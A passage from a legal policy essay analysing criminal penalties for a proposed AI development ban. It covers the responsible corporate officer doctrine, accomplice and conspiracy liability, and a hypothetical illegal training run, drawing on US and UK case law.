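| Developing a forbidden system | Recklessness | Felony, ten years | The same, plus destruction of the model |
| Developing or keeping a forbidden system | Knowledge | Felony, 20 years | The same, plus loss of the charter if senior managers took part |

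Concealment needs a high maximum sentence because otherwise executives could shorten their expected time in prison by destroying evidence. Suppose an executive has trained a forbidden model and expects 15 years in prison if convicted. With the training logs, prosecutors have a 60% chance of convicting her, so her expected sentence is nine years. If she deletes the logs, the chance falls to 30% and the expected sentence to 4.5 years. The UK draft's maximum for destroying records is two years, so even if she were certain to serve all of it, her total expected sentence would be only 6.5 years. With a ten-year sentence for concealment, the total would be 14.5 years, and she would do better to keep the logs.

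Existing US law covers some of this. Making a false statement to a federal agency can carry up to five years in prison, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can carry up to 20. Congress would mainly need to cover conduct that might fall outside those laws, such as training a model to do badly on a test.

### The case for one severe penalty

Sanders and Casar's summary lists a single maximum penalty for anyone who violates or tries to get around the bill's pauses and prohibitions. A supporter could argue that any violation that could lead to superintelligence is serious, and that grading penalties makes more sense for pollution, where a small spill does little harm. If a training run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth, the expected toll is eight million deaths. On this view, a lighter penalty for training without a charter would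 in effect let developers take a risk that nobody should be allowed to take, as long as they were willing to accept the penalty.

If the estimate is right, this is a good argument for a long maximum sentence for whoever starts the training run. The argument is much weaker for someone who files a report late, because her mistake adds far less to the risk and the inspectors need her to admit it. Under the graded scheme, an engineer who notices that her team missed a mandatory test last month can report it without serious consequences for herself. If the admission exposed her to 20 years in prison, she would have a strong reason to keep quiet, and the inspectors might not learn about the model until much later.

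A legislature could also set one high maximum and trust judges to be lenient in minor cases. The UK draft partly does this by telling judges to consider the offender's role and cooperation when sentencing for its most serious offences. But the engineer has to decide whether to speak up long before a judge considers her case, and her lawyer could not promise her a light sentence. A one-year maximum in the statute would give her that assurance.

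## The responsible corporate officer doctrine from Dotterweich to the present

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, courts can convict an executive of a violation they didn't know about, such as a test missed by an engineer several levels below them, as long as the executive had authority to prevent or correct the violation. American courts developed the doctrine in food and drug cases, where a first offence without fraud carries at most a year in prison. Prosecutors have rarely used it in recent decades, and then usually against executives they also accused of personal involvement.

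### Dotterweich and the mislabelled drugs

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, which bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to customers. The government charged him and the company over two shipments of misbranded drugs and one of an adulterated drug. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, "any person" who ships such drugs across state lines commits a misdemeanor, and the Act specifies no mental state for the offense. The jury couldn't agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich on all three counts. The court sentenced him to a $500 fine on each count and 60 days of probation.

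An appeals court threw out Dotterweich's conviction because it thought the only "person" who had shipped the drugs was the company. The U.S. Supreme Court reinstated it 5–4 in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that a company can act only through people, so everyone with a "responsible share" in the forbidden shipment was guilty. He accepted that this could be hard on someone who had not knowingly done wrong. But he thought Congress had chosen to put the risk on people in the drug business, who can at least find out what they are selling, rather than on their customers, who are "wholly helpless".

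Frankfurter refused to define which employees have a responsible share, and left the question to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries. A company president plainly could have one, but a warehouse foreman's liability would depend on the evidence and the jury.

Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting with three colleagues, thought guilt ought to be personal, and nobody had shown or even claimed that Dotterweich knew about the shipments. His best argument was that several drafts of the 1938 Act would have made directors and officers liable if they "authorized, ordered, or did" part of a violation, but Congress deleted that clause before passing the Act. It is odd to read a broader liability into a statute after Congress has removed a narrower one. A legislature can avoid this objection by naming officers in the text, as drafters of an AI ban easily could.

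### Park and the rodents in the warehouse

John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971, its inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse and found mouse droppings near the food and a hole that a rodent had chewed in a bale of lime Jello. The agency sent Park another letter. Acme cleaned up, but inspectors still found some contaminated food when they returned in March 1972.

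Acme pleaded guilty to five counts, while Park went to trial. He told the jury that he left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". After the second letter, the company's head of legal affairs had told him that a vice-president in Baltimore was already dealing with the problem, and Park didn't think he could have done anything more useful. On cross-examination he admitted that his system "wasn't working perfectly" and that mostly the same people handled sanitation in both cities. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each count.

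An appeals court reversed the conviction because the trial judge had not told the jurors they had to find some "wrongful action" by Park. The U.S. Supreme Court reinstated the conviction in 1975, six to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that officers must seek out and fix violations and, above all, set up measures to prevent them. He admitted that this was demanding, "and perhaps onerous", but thought the public could expect it of people who choose to run businesses that affect its health. The Philadelphia letter mattered because it had given Park a reason to doubt his subordinates before anyone inspected Baltimore.

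Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented with two colleagues, agreed with much of this, which he called "the language of negligence". But he objected that the trial judge had told the jury Park was guilty if he had a "responsible relation to the situation", without explaining what that meant. In Stewart's view, this amounted to telling the jurors to convict Park if they thought he was guilty. He thought a conviction should require them to find at least that Park had been careless, and he noted that a second conviction under the same Act was a felony punishable by up to three years in prison.

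### What prosecutors must prove

Since *Park*, prosecutors have had to prove that the company violated the Act, that the officer's position gave her the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that she failed to do so. They don't have to prove that she knew about the violation. Her job title alone isn't enough, because her authority must relate to the violation. Acme's head of advertising, for example, presumably had no authority over pest control, so he would not have been guilty however senior he was.

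An officer can defend herself by arguing that she was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. She has to produce some evidence of this, and the government must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that she did have the power. A freak accident that spoils a medicine during shipping would probably qualify. The size of the company probably would not, since Burger wrote in a footnote that even if nobody at the top of Acme could control daily conditions in 874 shops, it did not follow that Park couldn't keep 16 warehouses clean.

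In 1948 the Senate passed an amendment that would have softened this rule by limiting criminal liability to violations committed willfully or through gross negligence, but House and Senate negotiators removed it from the final bill.

### Purdue Frederick and Synthes

Prosecutors made little use of the doctrine in the three decades after *Park*, according to the law firm Skadden (2018). They returned to it in 2007 with a case against the Purdue Frederick Company and three of its senior executives. Employees had, with intent to mislead, marketed the painkiller OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers. The company pleaded guilty to a felony and agreed to pay about $600 million. The executives, including its president and its top lawyer, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor. They admitted that they had the authority to prevent or correct the false claims. They did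 not admit to knowing about the claims, and prosecutors never alleged that they knew.

The judge sentenced each executive to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a $5,000 fine, and ordered them to give up a combined $34.5 million of their pay from the company. Months later, the Department of Health and Human Services decided to exclude them from federal health programmes for 20 years, which was the most damaging consequence. Those programmes will not pay for anything an excluded person supplies, so few drug companies would want to employ one. Appeals within the department reduced the term to 15 years and then to 12, still longer than the three years that are normal after a misdemeanor.

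The executives argued that a crime that required no proof of mental state could not be a "misdemeanor relating to fraud", which was the legal basis for excluding them. In *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument because their convictions arose from their company's fraud, whether or not they had intended it. But it ruled that the department had not properly explained the 12-year length of the exclusion, and sent the case back.

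The Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group, published a critique in 2012 objecting that the exclusion could amount to a lifetime ban from the industry. The Supreme Court has allowed convictions without proof of fault on the understanding that the penalties are fairly mild, but losing one's profession is not a mild penalty. The objection is fair, because a court that looks only at the fine and the prison term will underestimate the consequences of a conviction.

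Synthes, a medical device company, tested a bone cement on patients with spinal fractures without the FDA's approval, and at least two patients died. Four executives pleaded guilty as responsible officers and received prison terms of five to nine months, according to *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers* (2022), a review in a medical journal. Prosecutors therefore didn't have to prove to a jury that the executives knew the trial was illegal and dangerous, but the sentencing judge stressed that they had known, and their knowledge determined how severe the punishment was. Leaving the question of knowledge to sentencing helps the government, because a judge at that stage can generally rely on any fact that is more likely true than not.

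### DeCoster and the question of fault

Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with about five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. Officials estimated that contaminated eggs sickened about 56,000 people with salmonella in 2010, and investigators traced the outbreak to the company. FDA inspectors found rodents in the barns and manure piled to the rafters. Quality Egg pleaded guilty to bribing an inspector, among other crimes, and the DeCosters pleaded guilty to the misdemeanor as responsible officers. Prosecutors accepted that neither man had known the eggs were contaminated. But the trial judge found that they had ignored warning signs and sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

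In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit upheld the prison terms by two votes to one, and the three judges disagreed about how much fault the law requires. Judge Diana Murphy wrote that the DeCosters were held liable for their own negligence in failing to prevent the outbreak, not for what their employees did. But she also wrote that Congress could punish this offence without requiring a guilty mind, because a year in prison is a relatively small penalty and a misdemeanor does little damage to a person's reputation. It isn't clear from her opinion whether she would have upheld a prison term for an officer who had been careful.

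Judge Raymond Gruender, who cast the second vote, was more definite. He read *Park* as requiring negligence to convict an officer for a subordinate's violation, partly because sending someone to prison for another person's act would raise serious constitutional concerns. Judge Arlen Beam, dissenting, thought due process forbids prison without some kind of guilty mind, and he doubted the DeCosters had even been negligent. He pointed out that federal rules did not require Quality Egg to test its eggs until July 2010, and that the company voluntarily recalled hundreds of millions of eggs the following month.

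The disagreement would matter most to a careful officer. Suppose the head of an egg company follows all the expert advice, but one barn is infected anyway, and only an extremely expensive daily test of every egg would have caught it. She had the power to order that test, so she can't say that prevention was impossible. She is guilty on a strict reading of *Park*, but not on Gruender's, because a reasonable person in her position would not have ordered the test either.

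Two of the three panel judges, Gruender and Beam, had serious doubts about imprisoning an officer purely for her position. The full court declined to rehear the case on 30 September 2016 (Katten, *DeCoster Rehearing Denied*), and the Supreme Court later declined to hear it. The law in the Eighth Circuit therefore allows prison for negligent officers, but whether careful officers can be imprisoned remains unsettled. Murphy's reasoning also depends on the penalty being small, so it does not support a long felony sentence for an officer who was not at fault.

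### Statutes that require knowledge

The doctrine has much less effect on the many federal crimes that apply only to people who act "knowingly". Eugene D'Allesandro was president of a Rhode Island company that took soil contaminated with a toxic solvent to a site without the necessary permit. Under federal waste law, prosecutors had to prove that he knew about the shipments. The trial judge told the jury it was enough that D'Allesandro was a responsible officer and knew or believed that illegal shipments of that type had occurred. In *United States v. MacDonald & Watson Waste Oil Co.* (1991), the First Circuit overturned his conviction. A consultant had warned him about earlier shipments, but he did not necessarily know about the ones in the indictment.

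Under the court's ruling, jurors may treat an officer's role and the warnings she received as circumstantial evidence of what she knew. But they must still find knowledge or willful blindness, so they could not convict a president who simply failed to ask questions.

In *United States v. Iverson* (1998), the Ninth Circuit read the doctrine more broadly under the Clean Water Act, whose criminal provisions expressly cover "any responsible corporate officer". Thomas Iverson was the founder and president of a chemical company whose employees poured wastewater from cleaning drums into the sewer. He argued that an officer is responsible only if she controls the activity or the company has expressly put her in charge of it. The court held that authority to control the activity is enough, even if the officer never uses it.

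The jury in *Iverson* had to find that Iverson knew about the discharges, not only that he had authority over them, although lawyers sometimes cite the case as if authority alone were enough to convict. There was also evidence that he had been personally involved in the discharges. The two decisions are therefore easier to reconcile than they look. Under a statute that requires knowledge, an officer's authority can show that she had a duty to act, but prosecutors still have to prove what she knew.

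### How often prosecutors use the doctrine

Prosecutors used the doctrine extensively in the 1960s and 1970s and then largely stopped, according to FDA Law Blog's *Will We See More Strict Liability Prosecutions?* (2009). Hogan Lovells' *Re-emergence of FDA Park Doctrine Prosecutions* recounts that in March 2010, after congressional criticism of the FDA's record on criminal enforcement, its commissioner told Senator Charles Grassley that the agency would make more use of misdemeanor cases against executives.

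*Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers* found that prosecutors had charged only 13 drug and device executives, from six companies, under the doctrine since 2000. Eleven pleaded guilty and juries convicted the other two. Prosecutors alleged some personal involvement or complicity by all of them except the three Purdue executives. Of the 16 largest drug-company settlements between 2000 and 2015 that involved the Act, only Purdue's led to charges against individuals under the doctrine.

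The true number of executives affected may be higher, because the search could not detect executives who accepted a different charge after prosecutors threatened this one. It also excluded food companies, and so left out the DeCosters and several others. *A Little Knowledge Goes a Long Way* (Faegre Baker Daniels, 2017) notes that prison is unusual even in food cases. In 2011 a listeria outbreak from cantaloupes killed 33 people. The two brothers who owned the farm pleaded guilty to misdemeanors, and a judge gave them probation with six months of home detention.

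The FDA cannot prosecute and must refer cases to the Justice Department. It published its criteria for referral in 2011. Officials consider the person's position, relationship to the violation and authority to correct or prevent it. They then weigh seven other factors, including whether the violation was obvious, whether it could harm the public and whether, as quoted in Medmarc's *FDA Prosecution under the Park Doctrine*, it "reflects a pattern of illegal behavior and/or failure to heed prior warnings". The agency counts knowledge of the violation in favour of referral but doesn't require it.

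These criteria fit John Park's case fairly well, since he had received a warning letter, but they give executives little protection because they don't bind the FDA. FDA Law Blog complained in *FDA Finally Releases “Non-binding” Park Doctrine Criteria* (2011) that the agency could still refer a case when some of the factors were absent, so "the criteria are not really criteria at all".

More recent cases follow the same pattern. In 2023 Paul Kruse, a former chief executive of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor over a listeria outbreak linked to three deaths and agreed to pay a $100,000 fine. Prosecutors had first charged him with felonies for allegedly hiding the contamination from customers, but the jury could not reach a verdict. The misdemeanor charge let them obtain a conviction without proving his intent. In December 2023, the First Circuit upheld the misdemeanor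 convictions of two executives of Acclarent, which had promoted a sinus device for a use that the FDA had not approved. The jury had acquitted them of the felony charges.

The closest modern counterpart to Park's case is from 2024, when Family Dollar, a discount chain, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor for keeping food, medicine and cosmetics in a rodent-infested warehouse in Arkansas and agreed to pay $41.675 million. The Justice Department announced no charges against its executives.

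Justice Department policy since 2025 makes a case against an unaware executive less likely. Executive Order 14294, issued in May 2025, discourages strict-liability cases. It does not directly cover the food and drug misdemeanor, which is in a statute, although FDA regulations often determine what counts as a violation. The department also closed the specialist branch that had handled most of these prosecutions and moved its criminal work elsewhere. However, the head of its Criminal Division told prosecutors in May 2025 to make pursuing individuals their first priority in white-collar cases. None of this changes the law, and since prosecutors normally have five years to bring a case, an executive could still be charged under the next administration.

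### The dispute over fairness

John Hasnas, a legal scholar at Georgetown University, argues that the doctrine increases corporate crime. It could do so by discouraging officers from reporting violations. An officer who discovers an old violation may already be guilty of failing to prevent it, and reporting it would give prosecutors evidence against her. Cautious people may also turn down jobs with authority over dangerous products, leaving those jobs to people who worry less about risk.

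This argument is much stronger against strict liability than against Gruender's version of the doctrine. If the law requires negligence, an officer who ran a careful inspection system has little to fear from reporting what it finds. Even under strict liability, an officer who thinks clearly would often report the violation, because hiding it could turn a misdemeanor that prosecutors seldom charge into an obstruction felony. People who have just discovered a disaster do not always think clearly, but a legislature could remove most of the problem by protecting officers who report promptly.

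Other critics accept that bad management causes violations but think the government should regulate the corporation instead. In his *Dotterweich* dissent, Murphy similarly suggested that a careless president might properly answer to his company and its shareholders. The government has effective ways to regulate corporations. After the salmonella outbreak, the FDA instructed Quality Egg to kill every hen and disinfect its barns, which surely did more for public health than three months in prison for the owner. Drug companies that settle fraud cases often have to accept five years of outside reporting and monitoring.

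But regulation of this kind usually begins after the harm, and the company pays for it. When Congress debated the 1938 Act, a House committee complained that some manufacturers regarded the existing penalties as "a license fee for the conduct of an illegitimate business". An executive who expects to leave before the regulators arrive has less reason to care about a monitoring agreement than about her own criminal record. The government can also use both approaches, as it did against Quality Egg.

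Amy Sepinwall, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, offers the most ambitious defence of the doctrine. In *Responsible Shares and Shared Responsibility* (2014), she argues that an executive's role in a corporation can make her share responsibility for its crime, even if she did not take part, did not know and was not careless. People often apply a similar idea in politics when they expect a minister to resign over a scandal in her department that she knew nothing about. An executive speaks for the company and takes credit for its successes, so it would be strange if she bore no responsibility for its crimes.

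Sepinwall argues persuasively that such an executive owes the victims something, perhaps an apology, her bonus or her job. The claim that the executive deserves prison is less convincing. A minister who resigns loses a position she held on the public's behalf, but a prisoner loses her liberty, and most people think the state needs a better reason to imprison someone than the office she held. Burger's argument that executives volunteer for their positions strengthens the case for prison only a little, because people also volunteer to drive, and the law does not imprison a careful driver whose brakes fail without warning.

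Negligence is a better basis for the doctrine. It would still have covered Park, who had a warning letter about the same people and the same problem, and the DeCosters, whose barns were in a terrible state. It might not have covered the Purdue executives, because prosecutors never said what they should have noticed. That is a real drawback for those who believe Purdue's leaders got off lightly. But prosecutors who think an executive should have noticed a fraud can present the evidence in court and let a jury decide.

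## Which executives and engineers in an AI company could be convicted

The responsible corporate officer doctrine applies to people with authority to stop a violation, which in an AI company means a few executives and almost no engineers. Prosecutors can charge engineers under the general law on accomplices and conspiracy, which can make someone who knowingly helps with an illegal training run as guilty as the chief executive who ordered it. ControlAI's UK draft would go further by requiring many people who helped to show that they had no reason to know what they were helping with.

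### One training run and seven people

Suppose Congress bans training a model that can automate AI research, and a company starts a ten-week training run. In week six, a test shows that the model can automate AI research. The head of safety reports the result to the chief executive and the head of research, who decide to continue. The person leading the run also sees the result and keeps supervising the work. In week eight, a research engineer who hasn't seen the result repairs a fault that would have ended the run. An outside director doesn't know about the result either, and a manager at the cloud provider knows only that the customer is renting many chips.

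The table assumes that the ban requires recklessness and that the ordinary law on accomplices applies.

| Person | Authority to stop the run | Knew the test result | Role after week six | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Yes | Yes | Ordered the run to continue | Guilty |
| Head of research | Yes | Yes | Agreed and passed on the order | Guilty |
| Outside director | Only with other directors | No | None | Not guilty |
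| Head of safety | Only if she has a veto | Yes | None | Depends mainly on the veto |
| Lead of the run | Only to pause it for technical faults | Yes | Supervised it | Guilty as an accomplice |
| Research engineer | No | No | Repaired a fault | Not guilty |
| Cloud manager | Could cut off the chips | No | Supplied the chips | Not guilty |

If the offence required no mental state, prosecutors could use the responsible corporate officer doctrine to convict the chief executive and the head of research even if nobody had shown them the test. If the offence required recklessness, their authority would only be evidence of what they knew. The head of research might not formally be an officer, but courts look at who is actually in control. In *United States v. Ming Hong* (2001), the Fourth Circuit upheld James Ming Hong's conviction under the doctrine because he controlled a Virginia wastewater company,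 although he had avoided any formal position there.

Even under strict liability, the outside director could argue that she was powerless to stop the run because she has only one vote. Prosecutors might reply that she could have demanded a board meeting, and their argument would be stronger if she chaired a committee with the right to see safety tests.

### Why a veto could put the head of safety at risk

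A head of safety who can only give advice would probably be innocent if she reported the result, the chief executive overruled her, and she went back to other work. American law rarely punishes people for failing to stop someone else's crime unless they had a legal duty to act. If the company's rules let her veto a training run, prosecutors could argue that she had such a duty, knew what the model could do, and still let it train for another four weeks.

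American regulators have used similar reasoning against a compliance officer. Thomas Haider was chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, a money-transfer company that some fraudsters used to collect money from their victims. The US Treasury brought a civil case against him personally. In a 2017 settlement, he admitted failing to terminate specific MoneyGram outlets after seeing strong evidence that they were complicit in fraud. He paid $250,000 and accepted a three-year ban on compliance work at money-transfer companies.

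ControlAI's draft would also make holding a veto legally risky for a head of safety who works abroad. The draft covers anyone who "directs, controls or materially influences" work in the United Kingdom, and clause 38 lists "project authorisation or termination powers" among the signs of such control. A head of safety in California who can veto training in London could therefore fall within the Act, while a California adviser without that power might not.

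A company's lawyers might take away the head of safety's veto, or a good candidate might refuse a job that included one. Either would make it harder for anyone outside the research department to stop a run. Supporters of the doctrine can reply that a head of safety who might go to prison has a strong reason to use her veto. Legislators could keep that incentive by requiring every large developer to give someone a veto, and by protecting that person from prosecution for a run she has vetoed, even if the chief executive overrides her.

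### Engineers as accomplices and conspirators

The research engineer could type the command that stops the training run, but her position gives her no authority to decide whether it continues. The lead of the run can pause it when equipment fails, but cannot cancel a project that the chief executive has approved. A prosecutor would therefore have only a weak argument that the lead has enough authority over the run.

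Accomplice liability doesn't depend on authority. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), one of the sellers in a marijuana deal fired a gun at a buyer who had run off with the drugs. Prosecutors said that Rosemond had either fired the gun or helped the person who did. The Supreme Court held that an accomplice to this armed drug offence must actively take part in the deal and know that a companion has a gun early enough to have a realistic chance to walk away. The Court also said that an accomplice can be guilty even if he helps with only one part of the crime.

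The lead of the training run is an accomplice because she learned about the forbidden ability in week six and supervised the training for four more weeks. The research engineer is innocent because she didn't know about the test when she made the repair. If she reads the result in week nine and carries on working, she becomes an accomplice too, and the threat of losing a well-paid job is not a defence.

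Accomplice liability is harder to establish for work done before the test. Suppose everyone on the project knew from the start that the model had a 15% chance of gaining the ability. The chief executive might be reckless for approving the run, but the engineers knew only that there was a risk, and *Rosemond* focuses on what an accomplice knows. Federal courts have not settled whether being aware of a risk is enough to make someone an accomplice to a crime of recklessness. Congress could settle this in the statute.

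Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a crime, and the general federal statute also requires that one of the conspirators act to carry it out. The maximum sentence under that statute is five years if the planned crime is a felony. Prosecutors can prove the agreement from people's conduct, so the lead of the run could be a conspirator without having attended the meeting in week six. Conspirators must normally intend the crime to happen, so the charge is poorly suited to crimes of recklessness. It would be much better suited to training without a charter, since everybody on the project may know the company doesn't have one.

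A conspirator can also be guilty of crimes that other members commit, if those crimes are foreseeable and further the conspiracy. In *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld Daniel Pinkerton's convictions for tax offences that his brother Walter had committed, some of them while Daniel was in prison. If the chief executive lied to inspectors to protect the run, prosecutors could try to hold the lead responsible for the lie.

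In *Smith v. United States* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a defendant who claims to have left a conspiracy must prove that he withdrew, and that merely ceasing to take part is not enough. A researcher who quietly moved to another team during a banned training run would be safer if she had told her managers in writing that she wanted nothing more to do with it.

The cloud manager has more protection because she sells an ordinary service. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld the reversal of conspiracy convictions against people who had sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up with illegal distillers. Knowing that a customer would make illegal spirits did not by itself make a seller part of the distillers' conspiracy. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld the conviction of a company that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine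 than an honest practice could use. Computing power is closer to sugar than to morphine because most customers use it lawfully. But a manager who learned about the test and then helped the customer disguise its use of the chips would be an active participant.

### Clause 22 of the UK draft

English law normally requires an accomplice to intend to assist or encourage the crime and to know the facts that make it criminal, a rule the UK Supreme Court restated in *R v Jogee* (2016). Clause 22 of ControlAI's draft requires neither. An individual is guilty if she is "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence, or takes part in activities that "constitute or contribute to" it. The draft doesn't define responsibility or set a minimum contribution, so the clause could cover even an electrician who wired the data centre.

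The clause relies on its defence to protect such people. The accused must show that she did not intend to take part in activities that "would or might" contribute to an offence, that she could not reasonably have known she was doing so, and that she took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The electrician should succeed easily. The research engineer might fail if other staff had been talking about the test and she never asked about it.

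The head of safety would be in the worst position, because clause 22 treats knowledge as a sign of guilt and her job is to know about dangerous models. If she objected to the run in writing and did everything she could to stop it, she would have taken all reasonable steps, but she would still have known what the company was doing. If a court also decided that her earlier work on the model made her partly responsible, she would have no defence under the clause, because it requires all three parts.

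Clause 12 requires the cloud manager's company to tell the government if it suspects that a customer is using its chips for an offence. If the company fails to report, it risks a civil penalty. But if the manager suspected the truth and kept supplying the chips, she could have contributed to the customer's offence under clause 22. She couldn't easily claim that she had no way of knowing, and she could face a life sentence.

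The defence also reverses the usual burden of proof. In *Woolmington v DPP* (1935), the House of Lords held that the prosecution must prove guilt, except where the accused pleads insanity or a statute provides otherwise. If "to show" in clause 22 means "to prove", the accused must persuade the jury that each part of her defence is more likely true than not, and a jury that thought her equally likely to be innocent or guilty would have to convict.

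British courts accept some reversed burdens of proof but not others. In *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), the Lords held that a driver who was drunk in charge of a parked car could fairly be required to prove that he had been unlikely to drive it. That offence carried a short maximum sentence. In a terrorism appeal they decided at the same time, three of the five judges held that a man accused of belonging to a banned group only had to produce some evidence for his defence, which prosecutors then had to disprove beyond reasonable doubt. This offence carried up to ten years in prison, and the judges reasoned that it could otherwise cover people who had done nothing blameworthy.

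A court would probably treat clause 22 like the terrorism offence, because the clause carries a life sentence and covers people who may have done nothing wrong. The government could reply that an AI researcher knows better than prosecutors what she understood and which precautions she took. Even the lenient reading would not help the head of safety much, because prosecutors can defeat the defence by disproving any one part of it, and her own report would prove that she knew.

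### Narrower ways to choose the defendants

Tom's Guide reports that the US bill's prison terms apply only to "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals". If that is right, they would exclude some of these people. The chief executive and the head of research are clearly company decisionmakers, and a head of safety with a veto may be one too. The lead of the training run is a borderline case. The cloud manager might count as an unaffiliated individual, and could then face prison for supplying chips while the engineers who trained the model would not.

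Prosecutors might try to charge the engineers as accomplices, but two cases would help the defence. In *Gebardi v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court overturned a woman's conviction for conspiring with a man to take her across state lines for sex. Congress had chosen to punish the person who arranged the transport, and the justices would not use conspiracy law to punish a woman who had merely agreed to go. In *United States v. Hoskins* (2018), the Second Circuit applied similar reasoning to a British executive who did not belong to any group covered by the US law against foreign bribery. If Congress wants to spare only junior staff who didn't know about the crime, it should write that limit into the statute.

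British statutes often use a formula that applies mainly to managers. Under section 35 of the *National Security Act 2023*, which covers espionage and sabotage, an officer is guilty of a company's offence if it happened with her "consent or connivance" or because of her neglect. Consent means that she knew the relevant facts and agreed, while connivance usually means that she knew and let it happen. Neglect means that she should have acted but didn't. The chief executive in the example consented. The outside director could be guilty of neglect if she had reason to ask about the model and didn't.

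"Officer" includes a "manager", but English courts have read that word narrowly in a similar law. Francis Boal, an assistant manager at the London bookshop Foyles, was in charge during the general manager's holiday when inspectors found serious breaches of the fire rules. In *R v Boal* (1992), the Court of Appeal overturned his convictions, holding that the wording covered only people with the power and responsibility to decide company policy. The lead of a training run would probably avoid conviction for the same reason. A large investor might not, because section 35 treats as a director anyone whose stake makes them able "materially to influence the policy" of the company.

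The formula applies only if the company itself has committed the offence. Horder's *Corporate Criminal Liability Under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025* explains that under English common law, a company commits a crime that requires fault only if, in effect, one of its directors does. If a head of research who isn't a director trained a banned model without the board's knowledge, the company might be innocent, and so the directors could not be guilty of neglect. The 2025 bill was meant to close this gap by making a company guilty of any crime that a senior manager commits within the scope of her authority. Horder thinks this goes much too far, since a company could be guilty of speeding if a senior manager who was late for a meeting drove too fast.

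Section 35 also sets the same maximum sentence for neglect as for consent, which for sabotage is life in prison. That is far too harsh for an inattentive director. The Bribery Act 2010 avoids the problem by leaving neglect out. A ban on AI development could instead include neglect with a maximum sentence of one or two years.

Another approach is to require particular executives to certify the facts. Under section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company must certify its periodic financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If she does so willfully, the maximums are 20 years and $5 million.

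Certification makes it harder for a chief executive to claim ignorance, but it does not prove what she knew. HealthSouth, an Alabama hospital company, inflated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Prosecutors charged its chief executive, Richard Scrushy, with false certification among other crimes, and five former finance chiefs who had pleaded guilty testified against him. His lawyers argued that those subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 the jury acquitted him of every charge.

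An AI law could require the chief executive and the head of research to certify, before each large run and after each compulsory test, that the government had received all relevant results. In the example, both executives saw the test in week six. If they signed a certificate that left it out, prosecutors could use their emails to prove that they had lied, without having to persuade a jury that the model could automate research.

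### What happened at Volkswagen and Uber

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected when the car was undergoing an emissions test and made the engine run more cleanly only then. James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the software, pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring to defraud the United States, commit wire fraud and violate the Clean Air Act. He cooperated with prosecutors, who recommended three years in prison. In 2017 the judge sentenced him to 40 months and a $200,000 fine.

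Oliver Schmidt had run Volkswagen's environmental and engineering office in Michigan. He misled American regulators about why the cars polluted so much more on the road, though he didn't design the software. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to violating the Clean Air Act, and received seven years in prison and a $400,000 fine. He wrote to the judge that he felt misused by the company, and that managers had approved the script he followed in a meeting with a regulator.

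American prosecutors charged Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. In 2025 a German court convicted four other former Volkswagen managers and engineers and sentenced two of them to prison. The American cases show that ordinary conspiracy law can send an engineer to prison even if he had little say over company policy, and that the people prosecutors can reach may be punished first.

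In 2016 hackers stole data about 57 million Uber users and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier breach. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the commission's investigation and of misprision of a felony, the crime of concealing a serious crime that somebody else committed. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge gave him three years of probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2025.

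Sullivan was convicted for hiding the breach, not for failing to prevent it. The head of safety in the example would face a similar risk of conviction if she deleted the test result to protect her colleagues, even if she had no veto. Uber's chief executive at the time, Travis Kalanick, knew about the payment, but prosecutors never charged him, and the judge asked why. Uber's new management dismissed Sullivan, disclosed the breach in 2017, and helped the prosecutors.

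### How far down liability should go

Broad liability gives more people a reason to report an illegal project or refuse to join it. Suppose 50 engineers know that a training run is illegal, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If fear of prosecution persuades a few more to report it, the company is very unlikely to keep the run secret. An illegal project also needs skilled staff, and many engineers would refuse to join one that could send them to prison.

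But an engineer who has already worked on the run for a month could incriminate herself by reporting it. If this risk cuts each engineer's chance of reporting from 5% to 1%, the chance that anybody reports falls to about 39%. Colleagues also influence one another, so the real figure could be lower. A broad law can therefore lead to fewer reports than a narrow one unless it protects people who come forward.

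Broad liability also makes it easier to blame junior staff. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, federal prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, a test pilot accused of misleading regulators. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Horder argues that if companies could hide behind their staff, prosecutors would have to focus on "hapless employees".

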